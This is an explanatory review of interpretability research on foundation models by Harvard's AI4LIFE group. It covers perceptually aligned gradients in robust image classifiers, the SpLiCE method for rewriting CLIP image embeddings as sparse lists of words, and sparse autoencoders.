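# Interpretability research on foundation models by Harvard's AI4LIFE group

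## What does the AI4LIFE group study, and what does a reader need to know first?

AI4LIFE is a machine-learning research group at Harvard University led by Himabindu Lakkaraju, an assistant professor in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. She describes her field as "trustworthy and regulatable AI", which in practice means the interpretability, fairness, privacy, robustness and reasoning of machine-learning models, including large language models. Interpretability is the effort to describe, in terms that people understand, what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. It is needed because developers design a neural network's training process, and that process sets the network's millions or billions of internal numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, that in almost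 all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

Some of Lakkaraju's earlier papers deal with misleading explanations. *"How do I fool you?"* (2020) is about manipulating users' trust, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) is about attacks on two popular methods for explaining single predictions. In its work on foundation models, the group is still concerned that an explanation can look right but be wrong.

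Usha Bhalla, first author of most of that work, is a PhD student advised by Lakkaraju and a graduate fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Suraj Srinivas was a postdoctoral fellow with Lakkaraju from January 2022 to August 2024 and then moved to Bosch, so his affiliation differs between papers. Alex Oesterling and Flavio Calmon are at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences. Bhalla and Oesterling contributed equally to the SpLiCE paper and decided the order of their names by coin flip. Two collaborators, Sebastian Bordt of the University of Tübingen and Asma Ghandeharioun of Google DeepMind, are from outside Harvard.

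The papers run from 2023 to 2026. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) was a spotlight at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) appeared at the same conference a year later. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) appeared online in November 2024 and seems to have stayed a preprint. Srinivas lists it under workshop papers and technical reports, and the bibliography ML Anthology, whose list for Lakkaraju runs to 2026, has no entry for it. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) appeared online in May 2025, and the final version came out at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. *Temporal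 Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) appeared online in November 2025 and was a talk at ICLR 2026, another major machine-learning conference. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) appeared online in April 2026. It comes mostly from the company Goodfire, and Lakkaraju is not an author, but it bears directly on the group's methods.

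### Embeddings and CLIP

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and many people then use for many tasks. It turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. One can treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The version of CLIP in the SpLiCE experiments turns each image into 512 numbers. Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) with 2,304 numbers, which it recomputes at each layer.

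Single entries in these lists rarely mean anything to a reader. Researchers who tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. Directions in the space turned out to be more promising, and so the angle between two embeddings matters more than any one of their entries. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

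cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

To compute the cosine similarity of two vectors, we multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) score exactly 1 because they differ only in length.

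CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Its training data are images with their captions. At each step the training procedure takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score high and the mismatched ones score low. For image i, with embedding zᵢ and caption embeddings t₁ to t_N, the quantity to minimise is

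−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(zᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

where τ is a scale that training also adjusts. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the images. Nobody has to sort the images into categories.

CLIP is given categories only when someone uses it to classify. To sort photographs into a hundred kinds of object, for example, a user writes a hundred short texts on the template "A photo of a {}", embeds each one with the text encoder, embeds the photograph with the image encoder, and chooses the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP gets no training examples for the task. It also gives interpretability researchers a quick test. If they replace an image's embedding with a simplified version and the classification doesn't change, the simplified version has kept the information the task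 needed.

### Explaining by pixels

An older way to explain an image model uses pixels instead of concepts. Let f(x) be the model's score for "dog" on an image x. The input gradient, ∇ₓf(x), lists how much that score changes when each pixel changes slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so its gradient does too and can be displayed as a picture. The strong spots mark where the score is most sensitive. The gradient is local, meaning that it describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if someone painted over the dog's whole head.

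For ordinary classifiers, these pictures look like noise. For classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations of the input, they often show the outline of the object. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the gradient points along the surface on which natural images lie. Unlike the later papers in this series, which study foundation models, theirs studies image classifiers, mostly small ones, and its explanations consist of pixels. It belongs here because it addresses when an explanation reflects structure in the data and when it is an accident of the model, a question that comes up again in the later work on words and features.

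### Concepts as directions

A concept, in the later papers, is a property that people can name and that a model may represent: "snow", "eyewear", "birthday party". The linear representation hypothesis is a conjecture about how models represent such things. In the formulation that Sharkey and colleagues give, it makes two core claims. Concepts combine by addition, so that the embedding of an input with several concepts is the sum of a vector for each. And the size of a concept's vector in that sum corresponds to the concept's intensity. With invented weights, a photograph of a dog in light snow might come out as

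x ≈ 0.9 d(dog) + 0.3 d(snow) + …

where d(dog) and d(snow) are fixed directions that recur whenever the concept does.

There is good evidence that some concepts work this way. Simple linear classifiers can identify many concepts from embeddings, and adding a vector to a language model's embeddings can shift what the model writes. But in at least some models, not all concepts do. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and found that the embeddings for the days of the week form a loop, while those for colours lie on a curved bowl with the hues running around it. These shapes affect the output. When the researchers moved an embedding step by step from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's word probabilities changed smoothly. A loop doesn't fit along a single direction, but it does fit in a plane spanned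 by two, so a sum of directions can still rebuild the embedding even though neither direction alone means "day of the week".

If the hypothesis is roughly right, explaining an embedding x requires a dictionary, which is a set of vectors d₁, d₂, … for different concepts, and weights such that x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … . But a dictionary broad enough to be useful has many more vectors than the embedding has numbers. With 16,000 vectors and an embedding of 2,304 numbers, there are far more unknown weights than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights generally fit perfectly. Most of them use thousands of vectors, which makes them useless as explanations.

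Sparse decomposition avoids this problem by keeping nearly all the weights at zero, which makes the fit slightly worse. The justification is an assumption, more about the world than about the model, that any one image or sentence involves only a few of all the concepts there are. The same assumption would explain how a model could represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which the field calls superposition. The vectors for different concepts then have to overlap a little, but the overlaps seldom cause confusion as long as few concepts are active at once.

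### Fixed and learned dictionaries

In SpLiCE, the dictionary is a list of English words and two-word phrases that the researchers fix in advance. CLIP's text encoder already gives every word a vector in the same space as the images, so the dictionary needs no training and the meaning of each entry is already known. The logit lens makes something similar possible inside a language model by expressing an embedding in terms of the model's own output vocabulary. But in both cases, the explanation can only use what is on the list. If a model represents a distinction that no short phrase expresses, the explanation will either leave it out or spread it over several approximate words.

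A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns its dictionary from the model's embeddings. It is a small network with two layers. In the notation of Bhalla and colleagues in the Temporal SAE paper, the encoder computes a long list of feature values from an embedding x, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned during training. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary vectors, and σ sets most feature values to zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ closer to x while allowing only a few features to be active. In the Temporal SAE experiments, the limit is about 20 of the 16,000 features per token.

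After training, a feature is only a direction with an identifying number, such as feature 11795, and has no label. To label it, a person or another language model collects the passages on which the feature is most active and guesses what they have in common. Bhalla and colleagues quote "Sentence endings or periods" as a typical label, and they complain that SAEs recover too many features like this and too few about what a text means. Sharkey and colleagues insist that a label is a hypothesis until someone has tested it. They also report that the features an SAE learns depend on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on chat transcripts had a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked.

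With a word list, the meanings are certain, but the model's embeddings may not really decompose into those words. An SAE starts from the model's own embeddings and captures them as far as it can reconstruct them, but it is less certain what its labels should be.

### Readable, faithful, useful for changing the model

Bhalla and colleagues wanted SpLiCE's decompositions to be "human-interpretable, useful, and faithful". An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

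Readability is the easiest quality to achieve and the one most likely to mislead. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Lakkaraju said that doctors find a language model's explanation of its own answer convincing because it names the factors they would have used themselves. Yet changing the values of those factors does not change the answer. Pictures can mislead in the same way. Srinivas and colleagues mention methods that produce visually striking maps that do not depend on the model's behaviour at all.

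An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. One way to check this is to replace the original embedding with a reconstruction from the explanation and measure how much is lost. The loss can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's embeddings were replaced with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Reconstruction cannot be the only standard, because the raw embedding would pass perfectly even though nobody can read it.

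The remaining demand is that the explanation should help someone change the model's behaviour. To intervene, researchers take a feature, say one labelled "snow", raise its value inside the model, and check whether the model writes about snow. Bhalla and colleagues, in the 2024 preprint, treat such control as a fundamental goal of interpretability. An intervention can fail because the text doesn't change, or because it mentions snow so much that it stops making sense, so they also score coherence. A successful intervention is also evidence of faithfulness, since it shows that the feature has the effect its label suggests. But control and faithfulness don't always go together. A label can be correct even if later layers hardly use the feature, in which case changing it has little effect. And an ordinary prompt asking for a story about snow changes the output without explaining anything, so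 prompting is the obvious comparison for interventions.

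## Why do robust image classifiers have gradients that look meaningful to people?

A change to an image's pixels that is too slight for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier choose the wrong label. The main defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the procedure searches for the small perturbation δ that hurts the model most, and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to do better on the perturbed image:

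min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

L is the loss on image x with label y, and ε limits the size of the perturbation. This objective contains no term for how the model's gradients look. But when Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted the input gradients of robust models trained this way in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), the gradients followed edges and other visible features instead of looking like noise. They only scaled and clipped the values for display. Their explanation was that people also ignore tiny pixel changes, so a model that learns to ignore them relies on features closer to the ones people use.

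A robust classifier's gradients can be used to generate recognizable images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from a random seed image and repeatedly changed its pixels in the direction that raised the score of a chosen class. With a robust classifier, the result looked like a member of that class. The classifier they used for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was only 45% accurate. Its images scored better than those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on one automatic quality measure (an Inception Score of 259 against 233) but much worse on another (a Fréchet Inception Distance of 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suspect that the Inception Score overrated their images, because it rewards images that a classifier labels confidently, and adversarial examples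 have that property too.

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same effect with randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. The effect is therefore not unique to adversarial training, but they did not establish its cause.

Srinivas and colleagues use the name "perceptually aligned gradients" for three phenomena: the readable gradients, the ability to generate images by following them, and the success of SmoothGrad, a method that averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of an image to get a sharper picture. SmoothGrad belongs with the others because this average is the gradient of a smoothed, and therefore more robust, version of the model. They call their account a first explanation, but the basic idea is a little older. *MAGIC* (2022), a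 paper on image synthesis, credits Kim and colleagues with the conjecture that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold. Srinivas and colleagues made the idea measurable and connected it to the behaviour of an ideal classifier.

### On and off the manifold

An image of 32 by 32 colour pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and nearly all points in that space look like static. The manifold assumption is that natural images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. The tangent space of this surface at an image x contains the directions in which one can move a little from x and still have a natural image. Let P be the projection onto the tangent space and P⊥ the projection onto the directions at right angles to it. A noise vector u is on-manifold if Pu = u and off-manifold if Pu = 0. Any other noise vector is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold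 part.

Let f(x) be the model's output for one class. The model has relative off-manifold robustness, at level ρ₁, if

E[(f(x + P⊥u) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

The ratio compares the model's response to the off-manifold part of the noise with its response to all of it. On-manifold gradient alignment, at level ρ₂, is a condition on the gradient alone:

‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

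The numerator is the squared length of the part of the gradient that lies outside the tangent space. If ρ₂ is 0, the gradient lies entirely along the manifold.

The two conditions are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, for normally distributed noise as its size goes to zero (Theorem 1). The proof uses a Taylor expansion, which reduces f(x + u) − f(x) to ∇f(x)·u for tiny noise u. If the noise has variance σ² in every pixel, the mean square of that quantity is σ²‖∇f(x)‖². With only the off-manifold part of the noise, it is σ²‖P⊥∇f(x)‖². Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and leaves the alignment ratio. For larger noise, the proof needs an assumption about how curved the manifold is, since a long step away from a curved surface can land on another part of it.

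An example with two pixels shows why a trained model might violate both conditions. Suppose every image has the form (x₁, 0), the mean square of x₁ is 1, and the correct output is x₁. The manifold is the horizontal axis. The model

f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂

fits the data perfectly because x₂ is always 0. Its gradient is (1, 3), with squared length 10, and 9/10 of that is off-manifold. Noise changes the output by u₁ + 3u₂, which has mean square 10σ², and the off-manifold part of the noise accounts for 9σ². So the robustness ratio is also 9/10, here for noise of any size because the model is linear.

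Ordinary training doesn't remove the 3, because the weight on the second pixel never affects the error and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved something similar for small neural networks in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. If the training data lie in a flat subspace, the parts of the first-layer weights at right angles to it keep their random initial values, and the network keeps a large gradient in directions in which the data don't vary. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on squared weights reduce this gradient.

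In the two-pixel example, such a penalty changes the quantity to minimise to

(w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The best w₂ is 0, and setting it to 0 doesn't reduce accuracy. The best w₁ is 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 0.1 and 0.1 for λ = 9. The penalty treats both pixels alike, but it conflicts with fitting the data only on the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues make the same argument about neural networks with a penalty on the squared gradient. They split the penalty into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part, and argue that only the on-manifold part trades off against accuracy.

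Under heavy regularisation, the linear model in the example loses accuracy, but its gradient stays aligned with the manifold. At λ = 9, its outputs are a tenth of what they should be, yet its gradient, (0.1, 0), still lies exactly on the manifold. The deep networks in the experiments lose both accuracy and alignment, which the example can't show.

### What an ideal classifier would respond to

A gradient can lie on the data manifold and still be a poor explanation. Slightly changing the sky in a photograph of a bird gives another natural image, so a gradient that highlights only the sky could be on-manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. A mask m(x) marks signal pixels with 1 and distractor pixels with 0. The distractor pixels, taken together, must be statistically independent of the label. Of the masks that meet this condition, the definition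 uses the one with the fewest signal pixels.

Theorem 2 concerns the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows exactly how probable every image is under each class and computes the label probabilities from that. If the classes are equally common, its gradient is

∇ log p(y=i | x) = ∇ log p(x | y=i) − Σⱼ p(y=j | x) ∇ log p(x | y=j)

On the distractor pixels, every gradient on the right-hand side is the same vector d, because the distractor doesn't depend on the class. The label probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients there cancel to d − d = 0. The gradient of the ideal classifier therefore lies on what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal manifold. Images off the data manifold have probability zero, which leaves these gradients undefined, so the argument uses a slightly noisy version of the data distribution. This step deserves some caution, because the proof assumes by definition that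 the noisy distribution's gradients run along the manifold.

Neither theorem is about human perception or about networks that anyone has trained. Two hypotheses have to fill the gap:

- Gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.
- Robust models are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold.

The claim about robust models is surprising because the usual training objectives penalise sensitivity equally in all directions. The trade-off in the two-pixel example is the main theoretical reason to believe the claim.

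### The experiments

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used adversarial training, randomized smoothing, a penalty on the gradient's length and one on how much noise changes the output, each at many strengths, and plotted results over 10 random seeds. To estimate the tangent spaces, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image (here to 128 numbers) and rebuilds it. Changing those numbers moves the rebuilt image in directions that span a 128-dimensional tangent space. They then perturbed images by a fixed amount on or off the estimated manifold and measured how much the model's output changed.

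With little or no regularisation, the networks responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As regularisation increased, the off-manifold response fell steadily below the on-manifold response, which stayed roughly constant. With still more regularisation, the on-manifold response also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. This pattern matched the trade-off argument's prediction and was the same across training methods.

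The crossing shows only that a network's gradient lies closer to the estimated manifold than a random direction would. Of the 3,072 dimensions, 2,944 are off the manifold, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length there. At that same share, the network responds equally to small on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal size. Most of the gradient may still be off-manifold after the crossing, so the size of the gap after it is more informative.

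The researchers measured perceptual alignment by comparing the classifiers' gradients with the score, ∇ₓ log p(x | y), because they could not compute the gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier. The score is the direction of pixel changes that would make the image more probable. They estimated it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ, the estimated score is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². They compared the score and gradient using LPIPS, which measures the visual similarity of two pictures by passing both through an older image classifier, AlexNet, and comparing the activations.

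On CIFAR-10, similarity to the score rose with regularisation, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. On ImageNet, similarity rose in robust models that other researchers had trained. On ImageNet-64, which has smaller images, the researchers also trained extremely robust models, and both similarity and accuracy eventually fell.

Srinivas and colleagues use these curves to distinguish three regimes. Weakly robust models are accurate but too sensitive off the manifold, and their gradients look like noise. Bayes-aligned models are accurate and relatively insensitive off the manifold, and their gradients are readable. Excessively robust models also fail to respond to changes that matter, so they lose accuracy and their gradients become less readable. The researchers conclude that robustness benchmarks should distinguish between the two kinds of noise, and that nobody should aim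 for more robustness than the Bayes optimal classifier has.

A last experiment tested the distinction between signal and distractor. The researchers placed the letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. The letter was always the same, so it carried no information about the digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

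### How well does the explanation hold up?

Theorem 1 follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient as the model's response to tiny changes in its input, since a model that barely responds to off-manifold changes must have little gradient in those directions. The explanation therefore depends mainly on the two hypotheses, and the evidence for them is correlational. Stronger regularisation changes many properties of a network at once, and none of the experiments made a network robust only off the manifold. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) came closer to an intervention, but in the opposite direction. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, they trained classifiers to have aligned gradients and found that the classifiers became more robust. This supports a link between the two properties but doesn't show that the manifold is the reason for it.

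The measurements also don't fully match the hypotheses. The score covers the whole image, including the background, while the hypothesis about perception concerns only the signal. Only the MNIST experiment separates signal from background. No people rated the gradients. Still, the scores are an advance on the earlier literature, where claims that robust models are aligned with human vision rested mostly on visualisations, as the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out.

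Srinivas and colleagues concede that some datasets have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST the background is blank, and in datasets with many varied classes the background helps predict the label. The whole image is then signal, so the theory gives no reason to expect the gradient to highlight an object. They also say they have no rigorous account of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

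An older example from Tsipras and colleagues raises a different doubt, about whether people would find even an ideal classifier's gradient meaningful. In their artificial task, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only faintly related to it. Averaging the faint features gives over 99% accuracy, but an adversary can reverse them all with tiny changes, and any classifier with 99% accuracy is right on at most 19% of inputs under attack. The faint features are all signal by the definition above, so an ideal classifier's gradient would be spread across them. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold, though their method still relies on robust models' features to produce realistic altered images that change a classifier's decision.

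In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) propose a rival theory that doesn't rely on the manifold and instead assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input space. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that a close variant of adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances small gradients against low complexity. The type of attack determines how gradient size is measured. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the penalty is on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which favours gradients that are zero at most pixels. Consistent with this, training against such attacks made gradients sparser in their experiments with larger networks, while training against attacks with a limited total squared change did not. But Srinivas and colleagues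 used the latter kind of training on CIFAR-10 and still got readable gradients, so sparsity can't fully explain why the gradients are readable.

Off-manifold robustness also seems to hold only near natural images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random static and followed the gradients of 18 CIFAR-10 networks until each was at least 90% confident of a class. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled. The estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 for a standard network, about 250 for the most robust ones, and about 10 for natural images of a class. Most of the generated images still looked like static, and recognisable animals appeared only for a few classes in the most robust networks. These results are compatible with the 2023 theory, which concerns small changes to natural images,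 but even very robust networks confidently classify a vast number of inputs far from any photograph.

CLIP behaves much like a standard network in this test, since images that it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise. Yet in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) got recognisable pictures from CLIP models without robust training. They built each image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224 and adjusted all the layers together, which suppresses fine-grained noise. They also averaged the gradients over shifted and noisy copies of the image, which resembles randomized smoothing. In their comparison, however, averaging over such copies and over several models did not produce coherent images without the layers. So generating images from a classifier's gradients, one of the three phenomena that Srinivas and colleagues set out to explain, doesn't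 strictly require a robust model. A standard model's gradients already contain much of the information needed to form a recognisable image, and robust training is one way to make it visible.

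## Can a CLIP image embedding be rewritten as a short list of words?

SpLiCE takes the embedding that CLIP computes for an image and looks for a few English words whose CLIP embeddings add up to it. Its vocabulary doesn't contain the name of the curly-coated retriever, a black dog with a poodle-like coat. Across ImageNet's photographs of the breed, the top terms are "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

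### When a short list can exist

Bhalla and colleagues start from a model of where images and captions come from. Both reflect a list of concept strengths, ω, along with details ε that don't matter to the meaning, such as the lighting or the choice between synonyms. They prove that an exact sparse decomposition exists under five conditions:

- Any one image or caption involves only a few concepts, so most entries of ω are zero.
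- CLIP's embeddings depend on ω and not on ε.
- The embeddings are linear in ω.
- The image encoder and the text encoder give the same embedding for the same ω.
- The embedding of a single concept is the embedding of the word for it.

The second and third conditions make an image's embedding a sum Σ ωᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the embedding of an image that contains only concept i. The last two conditions allow a word's embedding to replace each cᵢ, and the first leaves only a few terms in the sum. The proof is short because the conditions assume most of the result. The researchers don't claim that the conditions hold exactly, and the conditions are mainly useful for identifying where the method can go wrong.

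The researchers tested linearity, which they consider the most critical condition, by pasting one image into the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another into the bottom right. They then found the two weights that best rebuilt the combined image's embedding from those of the two originals. If CLIP averages its inputs, both weights should be 0.5. The mean weights were 0.48 and 0.45 on ImageNet, and 0.45 and 0.42 on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The rebuilt embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.76 with the real one. For pairs of captions joined end to end, the similarity was 0.88.

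The weights support the averaging hypothesis, but a cosine of 0.76 means the two original embeddings account for only about 58% (0.76²) of the squared length of the combined one. The test also uses objects that sit side by side without interacting, so it doesn't show that the embeddings of "yellow" and "car" add up to the embedding of a yellow car.

### The method, step by step

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400m, a collection of 400 million image-caption pairs used to train many versions of CLIP. After removing sexually explicit captions, Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They also pruned near-duplicates (entries with a cosine similarity above 0.9) and dropped phrases whose similarity to the average of their two words was above the same threshold.

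The fourth condition fails in practice, and the next step corrects for this. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, which is known as the modality gap. In MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs, the average cosine similarity is about 0.3 between two images or two captions, but close to 0 between an image and a caption. The embeddings therefore lie in two separate cones, and adding up vectors from the text cone with positive weights won't produce one in the image cone. SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding, then rescales the results to length 1, which brings all three average similarities to about 0.

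This step could have discarded useful information. To check, the researchers decomposed the average image embedding and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photographs in general. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports that the same subtraction improves searches over mixed collections of images and text. The cause of the gap is still disputed. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes one account in which untrained encoders already produce separate cones and training fails to merge them. It also describes a competing account, whose experiments rule out the starting values as the cause.

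SpLiCE also requires every weight to be zero or positive. A negative amount of "tiger" has no obvious meaning, and even when a word has an opposite, CLIP doesn't embed the two in opposite directions. Pairs of antonyms had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 after centring, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would score −1.

Let z be the centred image embedding, C the matrix whose columns are the centred word vectors, and w the list of weights. Ideally, the method would find the smallest set of words that rebuilds z to a chosen accuracy, but there are far too many sets to search. It minimises this quantity instead, with w ≥ 0:

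‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is 2λ times the sum of the weights, so a larger λ gives a shorter list.

The solution is simple if the word vectors are at right angles to each other. Each weight can then be chosen separately. If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between z and word i, the part of the objective that involves wᵢ is

wᵢ² − 2sᵢwᵢ + 2λwᵢ

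which is smallest at wᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − λ). Take four words with similarities of 0.8, 0.55, 0.2 and −0.1, and let λ = 0.25. The weights are 0.55, 0.30, 0 and 0. Two words remain, and their weighted sum still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with z. But the penalty has also distorted the proportions. The first word was about 1.5 times as similar to the image as the second, and its weight is now 1.8 times as large. The weights are best read as a ranking with rough sizes.

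The real dictionary can't be orthogonal, because a 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 vectors at right angles to each other, and SpLiCE uses 15,000. Because its words overlap, a large weight on "lemon" leaves less for "yellow" and "fruit" to explain, so a word can be missing from the list even though it describes the image well. An iterative solver therefore has to find the weights together. The researchers wrote one for large batches that alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and applying the subtract-λ rule until the two answers agree.

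SpLiCE returns to CLIP's space by computing Cw, rescaling it to length 1, adding back the average image embedding and rescaling again. The result can replace the original embedding in any task.

### How well the short lists perform

Bhalla and colleagues recommend about 10 to 30 words per image. With 20 to 35 words, the rebuilt embeddings gave these zero-shot accuracies:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
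|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 (objects) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC2007 (objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The loss in zero-shot accuracy ranges from zero to nine points. With 512 words per image, it disappeared on all three datasets tested, including ImageNet, but a list that long is not a readable explanation. Zero-shot classification is also a fairly lenient test of this method, because the class names are often in the dictionary or close to words in it.

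The researchers ran ablations, removing one design choice at a time, and the results support most of the method. Without centring, accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions all got worse. Using a vocabulary written by a language model made accuracy and reconstruction worse. Allowing negative weights slightly improved reconstruction but added words for things that weren't in the picture.

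The user study compared SpLiCE with two methods related to concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a set of named concepts, then classifies it using only those scores. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in the training images, while later ones get a list of concepts for each task from a language model. Participants saw 20 ImageNet photographs that the models had classified correctly, each with the six most important concepts from two methods. They rated SpLiCE's concepts as significantly more relevant to the image and more informative. The researchers do not report a significant advantage for relevance to the model's prediction. That rating is the closest to a measure of faithfulness, but it only records how convincing participants found an explanation.

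### Finding and removing concepts

Averaging the word lists over many images summarizes a dataset. In CIFAR100's "woman" class, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. For "man", the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

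That check was necessary because a word can reflect CLIP's associations instead of the image's content. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's "kimono" class, even though all the photographs were of real people.

Since the embedding is now a sum of named parts, a user can delete one. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 at detecting glasses, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 at classifying gender. The edit affected gender more with a trained linear classifier, where accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 on glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 on gender.

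A similar edit can make a classifier more accurate. In the Waterbirds dataset, the training photographs mostly show landbirds against land backgrounds, so classifiers learn to rely on the background and do badly on waterbirds photographed on land. This imbalance appears in SpLiCE's lists, where the average weight of "bamboo" was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds in the training images, but nearly equal in the test images. Removing "bamboo", "hiking" and the forest words raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 0.48 to 0.60 and lowered accuracy on landbirds on land by only one point. Since the classifier still gets 40% of waterbirds on land wrong, either other words carry information about the background or the classifier has other problems.

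### What is in the missing part?

The most serious problem is that the rebuilt embeddings are not very close to the originals. The word dictionary was often no better at rebuilding them than 15,000 random vectors, as measured by cosine similarity.

Random vectors are a stronger baseline than they sound, because a large enough dictionary will approximate any embedding to some extent. By a rough calculation, the closest of 15,000 random directions to a given embedding in 512 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.18, and a well-chosen combination of 20 can get above 0.5. The words were far better than the random vectors at zero-shot classification, so what they recover is more useful. But since random directions fit the embedding equally well, it is hard to say that the words are its content.

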